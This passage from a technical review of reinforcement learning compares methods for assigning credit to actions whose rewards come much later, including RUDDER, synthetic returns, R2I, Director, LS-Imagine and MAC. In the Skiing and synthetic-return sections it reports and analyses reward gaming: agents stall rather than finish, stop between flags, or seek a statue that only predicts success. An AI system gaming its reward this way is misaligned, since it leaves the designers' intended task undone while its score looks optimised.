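Memory length is the number of recent observations needed to predict the next reward and observation as well as the full history would. Ni and colleagues prove that the best policy never needs a longer memory than this, though sometimes a shorter one is enough. In the farm example from the first section, the policy needs no memory after the agent chooses a seed, but predicting the bonus at step 500 requires knowing which seed it chose, unless the growing plant shows it. An agent with a world model has to make that prediction, so a delayed reward can require memory even when the policy needs none.

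The experiments compared two model-free agents. One used an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries forward a summary of the past, and the other used a transformer, which can access each earlier observation directly.

| | Passive T-Maze | Active T-Maze |
|---|---|---|
| Requires | memory | memory and credit assignment |
| LSTM | falters at 250 steps | fails at 250 steps |
| Transformer | succeeds at up to 1,500 steps | fails at 250 steps |

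The transformer's memory was good enough for 250 steps, and both agents reached the junction, so neither memory nor exploration was the obstacle, which leaves credit assignment. Deeper transformers helped at around 100 steps but not at 250. The networks were small, and a different learning algorithm might do better, but the results show that an agent can remember an event and still not learn to seek it out.

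### Skiing: a penalty at the finish line

The Atari game Skiing is the best-known case of delayed credit in a game that people play. The player races downhill through gates marked by pairs of flags. According to *Convergent and Efficient Deep Q Network Algorithm* (2021), every step brings a small penalty for the time it takes, but the five-second penalty for each missed gate comes only at the finish. The screen shows how many gates the player has yet to pass, so an agent that can read the number hardly needs memory. The difficulty is linking the final penalty to a turn made hundreds of steps earlier.

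After 200 million frames, DreamerV3 scored −29,965, MuZero −30,000 and PPO −29,926. Random play scored −17,098 and the human reference −4,337. Oddly, all three capable agents did much worse than random play, and their scores were nearly the same.

All three agents probably dawdled on the slope until the game ended. A near-perfect run takes about 500 decisions, which is 33 seconds at four frames per decision and 60 frames per second. The best possible score is −3,272, so the score evidently counts hundredths of a second. Random play takes about 1,300 decisions, or 87 seconds, and the rest of its score corresponds to about 17 missed gates. A player who slows down a lot takes about 4,500 decisions, or 300 seconds, which gives a score of −30,000. That accounts for nearly all of each agent's score and leaves no room for gate penalties.

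Discounting makes this a sensible thing to do. Each decision costs about 6.7 points, so at DreamerV3's discount factor of 0.997, staying on the slope forever has a discounted cost of

$$\frac{6.7}{1-0.997} \approx 2{,}200$$

Missing five gates brings a 2,500-point penalty at the finish. An agent that has missed five or more therefore scores better on its own objective if it never finishes. Early in training the agent misses most gates, so it learns to stall before it learns to steer through them. Stalling lengthens the delay between a missed gate and its penalty, which makes the link between them even harder to learn.

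With a discount factor of 0.9998, stalling forever would lose the agent about 33,000 points, more than any possible penalty. The agents that solved Skiing with the game's own rewards used discount factors this high. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) trained a family of 32 policies with different discount factors and different weights on novelty. A separate bandit algorithm chose among the policies, favouring those with the highest scores, and in Skiing it soon settled on a high discount factor. Agent57 scored −4,203 in Skiing and was the first deep agent to pass the human reference on all 57 Atari games. However, it needed 78 billion frames for Skiing, 390 times DreamerV3's budget.

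Most of Agent57's components seem unnecessary for this game. R2D2, a simpler agent with a recurrent memory, scored −4,596 when Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues raised its discount factor to 0.9999. With longer training sequences but no change to the discount factor, it scored only −10,784. The higher discount factor made R2D2 unstable across the full set of games, which is why Agent57 chooses a discount factor for each game.

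A high discount factor is not enough if the critic is unstable. *Convergent and Efficient Deep Q Network Algorithm* compared ordinary DQN with C-DQN, a version that trains on whichever of two losses is larger so that learning converges. With a discount factor of about 0.9998 and the same settings apart from the loss, C-DQN scored −3,697 and DQN scored −29,751. C-DQN used less than 0.1 per cent of Agent57's computation, but that comparison is not quite fair because C-DQN's settings suited this one game.

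Designers can also remove the delay by hand. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) describes an immediate reward for steering between the flags. The agent learned to stop between them, so the designers had to add a reward for speed.

None of these successful agents learned in imagination. At DreamerV3's default length, an imagined trajectory covers one second of the race.

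### RUDDER: rewarding changes in the forecast

An agent can learn which moments predict the outcome and move the reward there, instead of passing value back one step at a time. These methods can move a reward across a whole episode, while reward smoothing, discussed earlier, spreads it over a few neighbouring steps.

*RUDDER* (2018) trains an LSTM to predict an episode's total reward at every step. If $\hat g_t$ is the prediction after step $t$, the new reward for that step is the change in the prediction:

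$$\tilde r_t = \hat g_t - \hat g_{t-1}$$

Suppose the agent on the farm has picked the good seed in half of its episodes. Before the choice, the LSTM predicts 25 coins from the bonus. Picking the good seed raises this prediction to 50, and picking the bad one lowers it to zero, so the agent immediately receives a reward of +25 or −25. It gets no new reward for the coins that arrive at every step, because the LSTM already predicted them. The new rewards add up to the same total as the old ones, apart from a constant and any prediction errors.

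*RUDDER* compares its method with Q-learning, which bootstraps after every step, and with a Monte Carlo method, which averages whole returns. The delays tested were short, but as they grew from 10 steps to 50, RUDDER's learning time stayed roughly constant while the Monte Carlo method's rose nearly sevenfold. At a delay of 35 steps, Q-learning took about 100 times as long as RUDDER.

RUDDER depends on the LSTM's memory. If at step 100 the LSTM forgets the seed, its prediction drops from 50 to 25, and the agent loses the 25 coins it gained at the start. The prediction jumps again when the bonus arrives at step 500, so the credit returns to that step. The LSTM also has to process each episode in order, which is slow for long episodes.

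Later methods avoid reading the episode in order. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes several. One learns a reward $\hat r$ for each state and action so that the sum matches the episode's return $R$:

$$\min_{\hat r}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(R - \sum_t \hat r(s_t,a_t)\Big)^2\Big]$$

One variant needs less computation because it fits only a random subset of the steps each time, and the simplest gives every step an equal share of the return. All of these methods need episodes with different outcomes to learn from. A sum of separate contributions also fits poorly when actions matter only in combination, as when a key is useless without the door it opens.

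### Temporal value transport: crediting what the agent recalls

Temporal value transport, from *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value* (2018), uses the agent's own memory to find the cause. The agent stores its past states and can look them up. If at step $t$ it recalls its state from step $k$, the method adds its current value estimate to the reward at step $k$. In outline,

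$$r_k \leftarrow r_k + \alpha\, \hat V_t$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much value to transport. An agent standing at a door might recall picking up the key, and the pickup then gets credit for what lies behind the door, however many steps separate them.

This works only if the agent has a reason to recall the cause. A skier near the finish doesn't need to remember the third gate to ski well, so the third gate may never get any credit. *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment* (Raposo, Ritter and colleagues, 2021) identifies two further limits. The method transports a whole value estimate without estimating how much each of several events contributed. Both moments must also fall within the same stretch of training experience, which makes the method hard to use for delays as long as those in Skiing.

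### Synthetic Returns: predicting a reward from the past

Raposo and colleagues instead train a network to explain each reward by the states that came before it:

$$r_t \approx g(s_t) \sum_{k=0}^{t-1} c(s_k) + b(s_t)$$

Here $b(s_t)$ is the part of the reward that the current state explains. Each $c(s_k)$ is the contribution of an earlier state, and the gate $g(s_t)$, a number between 0 and 1, decides whether past contributions matter at this moment. The agent then trains on the reward

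$$\tilde r_t = \alpha\, c(s_t) + \beta\, r_t$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. Because $c$ depends only on the current state, the agent can compute it immediately, long before the real reward arrives. This is the synthetic return.

The clearest test is Key-to-Door. The agent has 15 steps to pick up a key, which earns nothing. It then spends 60 steps in a room with apples worth 1 point each, and then reaches a door worth 5 points if it has the key. IMPALA, a model-free agent, learned to collect the apples but not to pick up the key consistently. With synthetic returns, IMPALA learned to do both. The synthetic return spiked when the agent took the key and stayed near zero while it collected apples. In another version, the agent lost a point for each step in the last room and earned nothing for opening the door. Picking up the key still produced a spike, because the key let the agent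 leave sooner.

In another test, the agent had 20 chances to catch a falling ball and received its total reward only at the end. IMPALA caught 13 on average after 200 million steps. With synthetic returns, it caught all 20 after 60 million steps. The signal rose at each catch and dipped slightly at misses.

In Skiing, the agent trained only on synthetic returns, without the game's own rewards ($\beta = 0$). In its best runs, it reached human level in under 1.5 billion steps, about 25 times fewer than Agent57. Other runs did much worse, and the method was sensitive to its settings.

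The formula also assumes that past states matter at only a single later moment, and it doesn't account for how often that moment occurs. When several earlier states predict the same reward, nothing determines which of them gets the credit. A state can also predict reward without causing it. If successful agents usually walk past a statue on their way to the key, passing the statue predicts success, so an agent could earn synthetic reward by visiting the statue without taking the key.

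### Where an imagined trajectory loses the cause

Learning in imagination adds another difficulty because no observations arrive during an imagined trajectory. Anything the trajectory reflects about the past must come from the recorded state where it starts, either from the memory $h_t$ or from the observation there. Suppose the agent is in the apple room and $h_t$ no longer records whether it picked up the key. If it had the key in half of the recorded episodes, the best prediction for the 5-point door is 2.5 points, whether or not it has the key.

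Forgetting the key also affects the values of earlier states. Suppose that 40 steps after the pickup, the memory no longer records whether the agent took the key. From then on, the critic gives the same value whether or not the agent took it. Each earlier state gets its target from later ones, so the values become the same all the way back to the pickup, and taking the key appears worthless. Even a perfect critic and a longer imagination horizon would not help, because the states that carry the value backwards no longer contain the difference.

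One precaution is to give the agent the recorded history along with the state, as Ni and colleagues do in NEUBAY. The actor and critic still have to learn what to keep from that history.

### Why a recurrent state forgets

DreamerV3's memory is a type of recurrent network called a GRU, which rewrites its state at every step. To learn that an observation at step $k$ matters at step $t$, training has to trace the error back through every rewrite:

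$$\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_k} = \prod_{i=k+1}^{t} \frac{\partial h_i}{\partial h_{i-1}}$$

In the vanishing gradient problem, the signal shrinks with each step. If each factor shrinks it by 5 per cent, 0.6 per cent remains after 100 steps and practically nothing after 500.

The length of training sequences imposes another limit. DreamerV3 stores its model states in the replay buffer, so a replayed sequence can begin with a memory of earlier events. But training propagates errors back only to the start of the 64-step sequence, so a mistake at step 500 can't directly train the model to store information it needed from step 10. The model may still keep that information if it was useful sooner, or if it has learned to keep similar information.

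### Recall to Imagine

Samsami, Zholus and colleagues (2024), in *Mastering Memory Tasks with World Models*, replaced the GRU in DreamerV3 with a state-space model, which updates its memory $x$ by a linear rule:

$$x_n = \bar A\, x_{n-1} + \bar B\, u_n, \qquad y_n = \bar C\, x_n + \bar D\, u_n$$

The input $u_n$ contains the last action and the encoded observation, and $y_n$ is the output. An input from $k$ steps ago contributes $\bar A^k \bar B\, u_{n-k}$ to the current memory. If $\bar A$ were the single number 0.999, 37 per cent of that contribution would remain after 1,000 steps. In practice, $\bar A$ is a matrix initialised to preserve the input history. The model stacks several of these layers, with non-linear steps between them.

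The resulting agent, Recall to Imagine (R2I), needed two other changes. The encoder no longer reads the memory, so the model can process a whole training sequence in parallel, which makes it up to nine times faster than DreamerV3. In memory tasks, the actor also has to read the hidden memory $x$, because policy learning could break down when the actor received only the layers' output.

Samsami and colleagues tested memory and credit assignment separately. In one task the first observation determines the correct final action, and in the other the first action determines a reward that arrives after a delay. DreamerV3 learned both tasks with delays of up to about 30 steps. R2I kept learning at considerably longer delays, and its results on these and other memory tasks suggest a range of about 100 steps. Transformers still helped Ni and colleagues' agents with credit assignment at close to that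 length, so the two studies do not conflict.

A hundred steps is far short of the 16,000 that state-space models have managed on fixed datasets. Samsami and colleagues attribute the gap to the fact that a world model starts with little data, in which rewarded steps are rare, and has to keep adjusting as new experience arrives. The training sequences and imagined trajectories were also fairly short.

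### Remembering a maze

Memory Maze tests memory over longer periods. The agent sees a three-dimensional maze from the inside and gets a point each time it reaches an object of the requested colour. A new colour is then requested. An episode lasts up to 4,000 steps, so remembering the layout can earn an agent many more points. The table gives average scores from *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Burchi, Dharejo and Timofte, 2026). TWISTER is a 2025 agent whose world model is a transformer.

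| Agent | Training steps | 9×9 | 11×11 | 13×13 | 15×15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 100 million | 32.7 | 33.0 | 22.1 | 6.0 |
| TWISTER | 100 million | 28.2 | 33.5 | 29.7 | 23.1 |
| R2I | 100 million | 32.5 | 45.9 | 45.9 | 20.3 |
| R2I | 400 million | 33.7 | 52.3 | 60.1 | 42.0 |
| R2I, also trained during the test | 400 million | 33.8 | 52.4 | 63.0 | 54.1 |
| Human | | 26.4 | 44.3 | 55.5 | 67.7 |

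DreamerV3 does well in the smallest maze, but its performance drops sharply in the largest. Burchi and colleagues show an example in which the agent returns to its starting point and its world model predicts a future that contradicts what the agent had seen there. R2I beats the human player in all but the largest maze.

The last agent in the table stores the maze in the weights of its world model as well as in its memory state. At the start of each test episode, it copies the weights it learned in training. It then updates the world model, actor and critic at every step, drawing half of the data from the current episode and half from old ones. The old data keep the model from overfitting to its first few observations. By the end of a 4,000-step episode, this agent was earning rewards 54 per cent faster than plain R2I.

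In a two-dimensional version of the largest maze, R2I scored 172 without test-time training and 244 with updates that included the current episode. The same number of updates on old data alone left the score at 172, so extra computation does not explain the gain. The human player scored 201. Test-time training is slow, taking about 39 minutes per episode in the three-dimensional maze, and the agent did not use it while collecting its training data.

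These scores are weak evidence of how well an agent credits distant actions. Ni and colleagues estimate that the largest maze requires a long memory but credit assignment over at most 225 steps, because a good route soon leads to an object. An agent could master the maze and still fail to learn that a key matters 2,000 steps later.

### Redistributed rewards in imagination

RUDDER, temporal value transport and Synthetic Returns all train their policies only on real experience. Synthetic Returns looks the easiest to combine with imagination. A world model could learn to predict $c(s)$ for imagined states, much as SENSEI's model predicts how interesting a situation is. Picking up the key would then earn a reward within a 15-step imagined trajectory, and the critic would no longer have to propagate the door's value back through states that no longer hold information about the key.

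To learn $c$, the agent would need the earlier states of each episode, but DreamerV3 replays segments of 64 steps. The actor could also learn to seek out a statue that predicts success without causing it, which would be a new form of the false-reward problem.

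## Planning with subgoals, jumps and action sequences

Making each decision cover more time also shortens the delay, measured in decisions. If one decision covers $k$ steps, a task of $T$ steps needs about $T/k$ decisions, and the critic has to pass a distant reward back through about $T/k$ value estimates instead of $T$. The table shows the results for $T = 1{,}000$, without discounting and with targets that extend one decision ahead.

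| Steps per decision, $k$ | Decisions | Updates to carry a value back to the start | Growth of random TD errors | Possible action sequences per decision, with two actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 32 times | 2 |
| 8 | 125 | 125 | 11 times | 256 |
| 50 | 20 | 20 | 4.5 times | about $10^{15}$ |

These savings are relative to an agent that bootstraps after every step. DreamerV3's imagined targets already reach up to 15 steps ahead, so it needs at least 67 updates to cover the same distance. Eight-step decisions help it only if a target covers several decisions.

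As the last column shows, twenty choices among $10^{15}$ sequences allow just as many plans as 1,000 choices between two actions. Longer decisions make the search easier only if the agent picks from a small set of useful options, so each design needs a way to supply that set.

How much a distant reward is discounted also depends on whether the agent discounts per step or per decision. With $\gamma = 0.997$ per step, a reward 1,000 steps away is multiplied by 0.05 for any $k$. If the agent applies the same $\gamma$ once per decision, the reward is multiplied by 0.69 with $k = 8$ and 0.94 with $k = 50$, which amounts to raising the per-step discount factor.

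### Director: a manager and a worker

*Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lee and colleagues, 2022) introduced Director, an agent that divides the actor's job between two networks. A manager sets a goal every eight steps, and a worker picks the individual actions to reach it. The world model is much like DreamerV3's and still predicts one step at a time.

A goal is a state of the world model, which consists of 1,024 numbers. To make the choice manageable, a goal autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, reduces each state to eight symbols with eight possible values each. The manager picks the symbols, and the autoencoder turns them back into a full state $g$. The worker's reward at each step measures how similar the next state is to $g$:

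$$r_t^{\text{goal}} = \frac{g \cdot s_{t+1}}{m^2}, \qquad m = \max\big(\lVert g \rVert, \lVert s_{t+1} \rVert\big)$$

The worker's reward is 1 if the two states are identical and smaller if they differ in direction or length. The worker gets this reward at every step, so its reward is never sparse, and it gets none of the task's reward. The manager gets the task's reward, summed over each block of eight steps, plus a novelty bonus. The bonus is the autoencoder's reconstruction error, which tends to be high for states unlike those in the replay buffer. Both networks train on the same imagined trajectories.

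Hafner and colleagues designed two sets of tasks with very sparse rewards. In the ant mazes, a simulated four-legged robot with a camera on its body gets a reward only while it touches an object in the maze. An episode lasts 3,000 steps, or one minute. In the pin pad tasks, the agent moves a square across a board and gets 10 points for stepping on coloured pads in the right order. Six pads allow 720 orders, and the agent gets nothing for a partly correct one. These episodes last 2,000 steps, and the screen shows which pads the agent has activated, so the tasks hardly test memory. The baselines were DreamerV2, the predecessor of DreamerV3, and a version of Plan2Explore that pursued both the task's reward and novelty.

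| Task | DreamerV2 | Plan2Explore | Director |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest ant maze | learned | some early progress | learned |
| Three larger ant mazes | failed | failed | learned |
| Three pads | sometimes learned | clearly better than DreamerV2 | learned |
| Four pads | failed | some reward | learned |
| Five pads | failed | struggled | learned |
| Six pads | failed | failed | learned |

Director's results also depended on the manager's novelty bonus, and it failed in the ant maze without one. Giving the worker a bonus as well hurt performance because the robot's leg movements became chaotic. Plan2Explore had the same problem and often flipped the robot over. Novelty therefore seems to help most when it guides where the robot goes rather than how it moves its legs. The compressed goals mattered too, since a manager that directly chose all 1,024 numbers in each goal failed on the tasks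 with sparser rewards.

Discounting may account for part of the advantage. Director uses $\gamma = 0.99$, and its formulas apply this factor once per manager decision, which gives the manager a discount horizon of 800 steps. A reward 1,000 steps away keeps 28 per cent of its value for the manager, but only 0.004 per cent for an agent that applies the same factor at every step. Comparing Director with a DreamerV2 agent that uses a higher discount factor would help separate this effect from the benefit of setting goals.

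Director imagines 16 steps ahead, no further than other Dreamer agents. This is enough for about two manager decisions, so the manager's critic still needs more than 60 updates to carry value back over 1,000 steps.

### LS-Imagine: jumps within an imagined trajectory

LS-Imagine still makes decisions one step at a time but shortens the imagined route. In *Open-World Reinforcement Learning over Long Short-Term Imagination*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) extended DreamerV3 with a second kind of transition that skips the steps between seeing a distant object and reaching it. They tested it in Minecraft, where the agent sees only images and receives an instruction such as "Cut a tree".

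The agent has to learn these jumps before it has ever completed the task. It therefore simulates an approach by zooming in on part of the current image:

1. A small window moves across the image in a 9 × 9 grid. At each position, the method produces 16 increasingly close crops, which resemble a video of walking towards that spot.
2. MineCLIP, a model trained on Minecraft videos to match them with text, scores how well each fake video fits the instruction.
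3. The scores form an affordance map, which marks the parts of the image that look useful for the task. A faster network then learns to produce such maps directly.
4. If the map has an unusually sharp peak, the agent flags the moment as suitable for a jump and stores the zoomed-in crop as a stand-in for the view on arrival.
5. To find the length of the jump, it looks through what happened next in the real game for an image in which the target is at least as prominent as in the crop. It counts the steps up to that image and adds up the rewards along the way.

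The world model learns to predict the state after the jump, the number of steps $\Delta$ it skips and the reward $G$ collected meanwhile. The λ-return becomes

$$R_t = c_t \Big( G_{t+1} + \gamma^{\Delta_{t+1}} \big[ (1-\lambda)\, v(s_{t+1}) + \lambda R_{t+1} \big] \Big)$$

where an ordinary transition has $\Delta = 1$. Suppose one of the 15 transitions in a trajectory is a jump over 100 steps. The trajectory then covers 114 steps. The jump discounts later rewards by $0.997^{100}$, or 0.74, just as 100 single steps would. But it multiplies them by $\lambda = 0.95$ only once, while 100 single steps would leave them with $0.95^{100}$, or 0.6 per cent of their weight. A jump can therefore bring a distant reward into the target for an earlier action even if the critic has not learned about it yet.

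A jump involves no action, so the actor does not train on it. The agent ignores 30 per cent of the suggested jumps so that the actor also trains on the approach itself.

The table shows success rates after a million steps of training. Episodes last up to 1,000 steps, or 2,000 for iron ore.

| Task | Director | DreamerV3 | LS-Imagine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut a log | 8.7% | 53.3% | 80.6% |
| Collect water | 20.9% | 55.7% | 77.3% |
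| Collect sand | 36.4% | 59.9% | 62.7% |
| Shear a sheep | 1.3% | 25.1% | 54.3% |
| Mine iron ore | 7.8% | 16.8% | 20.3% |

LS-Imagine did best on all five tasks, although it took longer than DreamerV3 to collect sand. Director did worse than DreamerV3 on all five, so its success in mazes did not carry over to these tasks.

The best evidence that the jumps help comes from a variant that starts a new trajectory after each jump. This variant still trains on the states beyond the jump, but their value no longer reaches the actions before the jump. The variant performed much worse. Removing the jumps also lowered performance.

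These tasks were not purely sparse, however, because LS-Imagine adds a MineCLIP reward for behaviour that fits the instruction. It also adds a reward for keeping the target in the middle of the view, which mattered early in training. MineCLIP brings in knowledge from videos of people playing, which an agent in an unfamiliar environment would not have.

Zooming works only if the task requires getting closer to something. Li and colleagues say the method does not suit fixed cameras, two-dimensional games or tasks such as driving. Most trajectories with a jump contained only one, so the method usually skips a single walk and does not plan a series of distant stages. On a seven-stage task ending in crafting a stone pickaxe, LS-Imagine completed the last stage in 69 per cent of attempts and DreamerV3 in 32 per cent, but a separate planning method had divided the task into stages for both agents.

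### Predicting the outcome of a whole action sequence

A world model can also take in several actions at once and predict only where they lead. Park, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks*, use this idea in an offline agent called MAC. Its model maps a state and the next $n$ actions to the state after them:

$$\hat s_{t+n} = p\big(\hat s_t,\, a_t, a_{t+1}, \dots, a_{t+n-1}\big)$$

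A second network predicts the discounted reward over the same $n$ steps. With $n = 10$, ten predictions in a row cover 100 steps. The model takes its own output as input only nine times, so errors have fewer chances to compound, and the critic's estimate enters the target only after 100 steps.

MAC trains a network to imitate the ten-action sequences recorded in the dataset. To act, it generates 32 candidate sequences with this network and chooses the one its critic rates highest. Because the candidates resemble sequences in the dataset, the world model rarely has to predict the results of unfamiliar behaviour, so MAC needs no penalty for uncertainty.

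Park and colleagues tested MAC on three of the long robot tasks from *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* and on a shorter version of each, with up to 100 million recorded steps. The hardest goals take between 700 and 3,000 steps to reach. The table gives success rates in per cent, including those of SHARSA (the two-level agent without a world model) and an agent trained on $n$-step targets.

| Task | $n$-step agent | SHARSA | Best other agent with a world model | MAC |
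|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two cubes | 32 | 95 | 37 | 100 |
| Eight cubes | 0 | 19 | 0 | 30 |
| Puzzle, 9 buttons | 91 | 100 | 19 | 100 |
| Puzzle, 20 buttons | 19 | 91 | 1 | 99 |
| Humanoid, medium maze | 98 | 95 | 27 | 36 |
| Humanoid, giant maze | 82 | 43 | 0 | 0 |

Predicting whole sequences made a world model useful for the long manipulation tasks, where earlier world models had failed almost completely. It did not make one useful for the humanoid. Park and colleagues attribute this to the robot's contact with the ground, which changes its motion abruptly and makes prediction errors build up. A model-free agent avoids this problem because it does not have to predict the motion.

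MAC did best on the eight-cube task with action sequences of moderate length. It never solved the task with single actions, and its performance fell at 25 actions per sequence. With longer sequences, the model has to predict further ahead each time, and the robot carries out more actions before it can react to what has happened.

Action sequences also help without a world model. In *Reinforcement Learning with Action Chunking* (2025), the critic evaluates a whole sequence of $n$ actions. The recorded actions are then the ones being evaluated, so detours in them do not bias the $n$-step target. In an environment with randomness, this holds only if the recorded actions did not react to chance events during the sequence. The method learned from recorded data and then from further practice, and it outperformed earlier methods of that kind on six groups of long tasks with sparse rewards.

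### Planning at several time scales

The hierarchical planners of 2026 search for actions that would lead to a goal shown in a picture, and they need neither a critic nor a reward. But progress towards the goal can at first make the view look less like the picture. To put a cup on a shelf, a robot arm has to move away from the shelf first, and a planner that compares each predicted view with the goal may never choose that move.

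*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) trains two world models on recordings of robots, with no rewards. Both represent states in the same way. The low-level model $F^{(1)}$ predicts the result of single actions. The high-level model $F^{(2)}$ predicts the next waypoint, which may be seconds away, from a macro-action $l$, a short code that another network computes from all the actions in between. For the robot arm this code has only four numbers. Planning then takes two searches:

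$$\min_{l_1,\dots,l_H} \big\lVert z_{\text{goal}} - F^{(2)}(z_{\text{now}};\, l_1,\dots,l_H) \big\rVert_1, \qquad \min_{a_1,\dots,a_h} \big\lVert \tilde z - F^{(1)}(z_{\text{now}};\, a_1,\dots,a_h) \big\rVert_1$$

The first search looks for a sequence of macro-actions that ends near the goal. The first state $\tilde z$ along that sequence becomes the subgoal for the second search, which finds the actions to reach it. The robot carries out the beginning of the plan, then replans. The table compares the success rates (%) of this method and of planning with single actions alone.

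| Task | One level | Two levels |
|---|---|---|
| Real robot arm, move a cup | 0 | 70 |
| Real robot arm, move a box | 0 | 60 |
| Real robot arm, open or close a drawer | 30 | 70 |
| Push a T-shaped block, goal 25 steps away | 84 | 89 |
| Push a T-shaped block, goal 75 steps away | 17 | 61 |
| New mazes, nearest goals | 100 | 100 |
| New mazes, furthest goals | 44 | 83 |

The advantage grows with distance, partly because the high-level model predicts more accurately over longer horizons. On the robot recordings, the low-level model is more accurate over less than a second, but beyond about 1.5 seconds, a single high-level prediction is more accurate than a chain of up to 16 low-level ones.

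Compressing the actions also matters, as the earlier count of possible sequences suggests. When the high-level planner had to choose every individual action in each stretch, success on the furthest maze goals fell from 83 to 37 per cent, which is worse than planning with only one level.

Success still declines with distance, and the high-level predictions can lack the detail that precise movements need. On the real arm, most failures were near misses or errors in judging depth. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* suggests that a more abstract representation for the upper level might help over longer distances.

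*H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and Rabbat, 2026) takes a similar approach, giving every level its own learned representation. The top level predicts furthest ahead, and each level's predictions become subgoals for the level below. In a maze that a simulated ant must cross using visual input, three levels raised the success rate from 18 to 73 per cent and needed less computation than one level.

*Learning Multi-Timescale Abstractions for Hierarchical Combinatorial Planning* (2026) uses one model for both single steps and whole subgoals. A penalty keeps the representations of consecutive states close together, so the distance between two representations roughly reflects the number of steps between their states. With a single evaluation, the planner can then predict the result of pursuing a subgoal without simulating the actions.

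These planners solve only part of the problem for an agent that learns from rewards. They are given a picture of the goal, so they do not have to find the reward or learn to predict it. An agent without such a picture would need something like Director's manager to choose its goals.

### Unreachable goals and scarce examples

A high-level planner can choose a goal that the agent cannot reach. Director's autoencoder learns from states the agent has visited, but the manager may combine symbols into a state that cannot occur, such as a robot on the far side of a wall it has no way around. Training discourages this to some extent, because the manager's reward depends on the states the worker reaches in imagination, and a goal that leads to no reward there earns the manager nothing. But until some goal has led to a reward, only the novelty bonus distinguishes one goal from another. Hafner and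 colleagues also point out that the manager has no information that its choices represent states, so it cannot use what its critic has learned about a state when deciding whether to make that state a goal.

The upper level of the two-level robot planner chooses a subgoal without checking whether the lower level can reach it. It only restricts its macro-actions to the range covered in training. MAC is safer because it proposes action sequences that have already been carried out, but this also prevents it from producing a manoeuvre that is absent from the data.

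Long decisions also leave fewer examples to learn from. A 1,000-step episode contains 1,000 single-step decisions but only 20 non-overlapping stretches of 50 steps. A learner can use all 951 overlapping stretches, but neighbouring ones share 49 of their 50 steps, and if only one recorded route leads to the reward, the overlap does not add another. The shortage is even greater in imagination, where each of Director's trajectories trains the worker on 16 actions and the manager on about two. A trajectory of that length would not contain one complete 50-step decision. According to Hafner and colleagues, adding more levels would require exponentially longer training sequences unless the world model learned to skip steps, as MAC's does.

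While the worker is still learning, the same goal leads it to different places at different times. A manager trained on recorded experience therefore learns from outcomes that the current worker may no longer produce. Director avoids this problem by training its manager on imagined trajectories, which always use the current worker.

### When short segments hide the better choice

*Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nidadala and Guthi, 2026) raises a more basic objection by proving that a learner given only short segments of recorded episodes may be unable to tell a good policy from a bad one, however much data it has.

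In the smallest example, the agent makes only one real decision, which is whether to go left or right at the start. Both choices lead into the same corridor, where it can only walk straight for $H$ steps. At the end it receives 1 point if it went left and nothing if it went right. An episode therefore has $H + 2$ steps. Suppose the learner gets only segments of $H$ steps that begin just after the first choice. Every segment shows the same walk along the corridor and contains neither the choice nor the reward. The data are therefore identical for left and right, and no algorithm can do better than guessing.

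The example works only if the segments leave out the first action and the states in the corridor don't reveal which way the agent went. If the corridor had a red carpet after a left turn and a blue one after a right turn, and the learner saw whole episodes in overlapping pieces, it could work out which turn earns the point. The last piece would show that red leads to a point, and the critic could carry this value back along the red carpet to the left turn.

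This is why the result does not contradict the success of SHARSA, MAC or $n$-step targets. These methods shorten the chain of updates but keep the critic's estimate of everything that follows each segment. Their training segments can start anywhere, including at the first decision. In the robot tasks, the state also shows the positions of the cubes or buttons, so the effect of an early action remains visible. Nidadala and Guthi present the theorem as a complement to the experiments. In their terms, shortening is safe only if any two policies with different returns look different in at least one segment the learner can use.

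Another of their examples shows what goes wrong without a critic's estimate at the end. At each of 11 steps, a greedy action earns 1 point and a patient one earns nothing, but taking even one greedy action brings a single penalty of 100 points after the last step. A learner that counts only the first 11 steps takes the greedy action every time and ends up with −89 points, when it could have earned 0 by always taking the patient one. In a third example, the learner's representation does not distinguish between two different routes. An agent has the same problem if its world model does not retain whether the agent picked up the key.

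### Reading the rules instead of learning them

In the corridor example, the program that runs the environment must contain an instruction that gives a point for having gone left. Anyone who can read the program can work out the right choice without seeing an episode. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning*. They gave a coding agent, OpenAI's Codex running on GPT-6 Astra, the source code of an environment and had it write a policy as an ordinary program. They call the source code a readable world model. It contains the environment's real rules, so the agent does not have to learn or write a model.

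The coding agent reads the code, works out which actions lead to reward, and writes a program of decision rules. It can then run the program and revise it based on its failures. The finished policy receives only the observations a trained agent would receive, and it runs without the language model. In a StarCraft battle, for example, one rule makes long-range units retreat between shots whenever an enemy comes too close.

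To test sparse rewards, Zhang and colleagues removed all intermediate rewards from the source code and trained standard agents under the same conditions. The results are the percentage of battles won in StarCraft and the percentage of successful episodes in DoorKey, a grid world where the agent needs a key to open a door.

| Task | Trained agent, dense rewards | Trained agent, sparse rewards | Written policy, dense rewards | Written policy, sparse rewards |
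|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, 3 units against 5 | 70 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| StarCraft, 8 against 9, one unit type | 95 | 0 | 85 | 56 |
| StarCraft, 8 against 9, mixed units | 6 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| StarCraft, Corridor | 0 | 0 | 99 | 100 |
| DoorKey | 12 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The written policies also landed a simulated spacecraft almost every time without intermediate rewards, while the trained agent's landings became much worse. The written policies did clearly worse only in the second StarCraft battle.

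The trained agents in the table, QMIX and DQN, have no world model and no special method of exploration, so they are weak baselines for tasks with sparse rewards, and DreamerV3 is a better comparison. In its original form, DoorKey gives a reward only at the end. DreamerV3 needed 400,000 steps to reach an 80 per cent success rate there, while the coding agent needed 1,789, including its failed attempts. In a grid world that requires the agent to remember an object, DreamerV3 did not reach 80 per cent within ten million steps, while the coding agent reached it in 1,221.

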